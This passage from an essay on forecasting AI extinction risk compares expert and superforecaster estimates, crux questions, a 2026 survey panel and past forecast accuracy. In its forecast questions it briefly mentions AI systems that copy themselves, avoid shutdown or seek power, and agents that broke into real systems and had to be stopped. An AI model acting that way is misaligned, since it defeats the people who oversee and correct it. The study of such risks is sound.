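Good cruxes were hard to find. A person's current estimate has to equal the probability-weighted average of her possible future estimates, so she can't expect in advance to move in one direction. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a sceptic at 1% who thinks an event has a 20% chance of happening. If it happens, her estimate rises to 3.37%, and if it doesn't, it falls to 0.41%. The weighted average, 0.2 × 3.37% + 0.8 × 0.41%, is about 1%. This kind of question was among the more informative in the study, even though neither answer would bring her close to the concerned group's estimates.

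In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) looked for better questions by asking 21 experts and three superforecasters in interviews which events would change their estimate of the risk of AI-caused extinction by 2100. They turned the answers into 75 precise questions, and eight superforecasters judged how likely each event was and how much it would change their own estimate. The questions due to resolve by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on forecasting websites.

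The table combines the main results of the two studies.

| Event | Whom it would move |
|---|---|
| By 2030, METR or a similar group finds that an AI can copy itself, gather resources and avoid shutdown | It would worry sceptics more; if it doesn't happen, the concerned group would worry less |
| By 2050, AI causes deaths on a large scale and the response is ineffectual | Superforecasters, more than any other event compared |
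| By 2030, AI systems shut many people out of ordinary life, for example by keeping 5% of a country's voters from a national election | Superforecasters and experts |
| By 2050, developers have to disable an AI that has been seeking power | Superforecasters and experts |
| By 2030, a pathogen that could cause extinction becomes feasible | Superforecasters |
| By 2070, there is still no AGI that passes demanding tests of alignment | Experts |

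None of these questions would settle the matter. On a scale where 100% means learning for certain whether AI causes extinction, the superforecasters rated the question about large-scale deaths at 6.3% and the one about exclusion from ordinary life at 3.6%. In the debate study, answering the METR question would on average have closed only about 5% of the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant.

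Sceptics want evidence that AI has done harm or resisted control, while experts also care a lot about whether anyone knows how to make powerful AI trustworthy. Progress in many AI capabilities and near-term economic effects were both weak cruxes in the debate study, although the superforecasters in *Conditional Trees* rated AI revenue as their third most informative question. Both studies had tiny samples, and nearly all the experts were worried while nearly all the superforecasters weren't. We therefore can't tell whether the two groups want different evidence because of their training or because of their existing opinions.

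The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 resembles some of the events on the list, since OpenAI had to stop agents that had broken into real systems. But it caused no deaths and didn't show that the agents could survive without their owner's support. By the sceptics' stated standards, the attack should have raised their estimates somewhat. No one has published a repeat of either study to check whether it did.

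### The 2026 panel

The Forecasting Research Institute now also regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives results from May and June 2026, a month before the attack. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median superforecaster was slightly more pessimistic, at 70%.

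The panel also estimated the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe that killed more than 10% of humanity within five years. Its estimates depended heavily on how fast AI improved before 2030.

| Median expert's estimate | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Slow progress means that AI remains a capable assistant to human workers, while rapid progress means that it matches or beats the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. These experts' risk estimate for 2100 is five times as high under rapid progress as under slow progress, so they see capability as a large part of the risk. Forecasters on both sides said that faster progress is dangerous because it leaves people less time to adapt. Part of the apparent effect of capability therefore comes from people's response lagging behind.

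The 10% is not an estimate of takeover, since either a takeover or a catastrophe of this kind could happen without the other.

The panel's median expert and median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict an AI's first public release on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, soon after the survey closed, the US government ordered a halt to foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. The order doesn't count as such a restriction because both models were already on the market, but it is some evidence that a government can act quickly against a particular AI.

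The results of such surveys can be misread if readers don't check the questions. The institute revised *Introducing LEAP*, its first account of the panel, after readers objected to how it had presented a question that involved predicting other people's judgements.

### What past forecasts say about whom to trust

Some of the 2022 tournament's questions now have answers, so its forecasts can be tested. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the probabilities that experts and superforecasters gave to four AI results that later occurred.

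| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated AI, but the superforecasters underestimated it more. A reader who had trusted the groups equally about AI progress should shift towards the experts after each result by the ratio of the probabilities the two groups gave it, which is between two and four to one. All four results came from the same rapid improvement in language models, so it is more sensible to count them as little more than one surprise. Multiplying the four ratios would favour the experts by about 65 to one, but only if the results were independent.

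The experts' advantage also disappears outside AI. Across all 38 questions with known answers, including those on climate and weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters did no better than predicting that nothing would change. People who did well on these questions did not share a particular view about the risk of extinction. Short-range accuracy so far therefore gives little reason to prefer either group's figure for 2100.

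Underestimating AI progress also affects some premises much more than others. The superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's report already put the timelines premise at 80%, higher than he did. Raising it to 100% would lift the product of their medians only from 0.21% to 0.26%. Their past underestimates of AI progress would matter much only if faster progress made people less able to recover from a disaster, as the 2026 panel suggests it might. If it also raised their estimate for the disempowerment premise from 5% to 25%, the product would be about 1.3% with timelines at 100%.

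All four AI results measured what a model could do in an exam, so none of them tested the premise about whether people would regain control after an AI had done a trillion dollars of damage.
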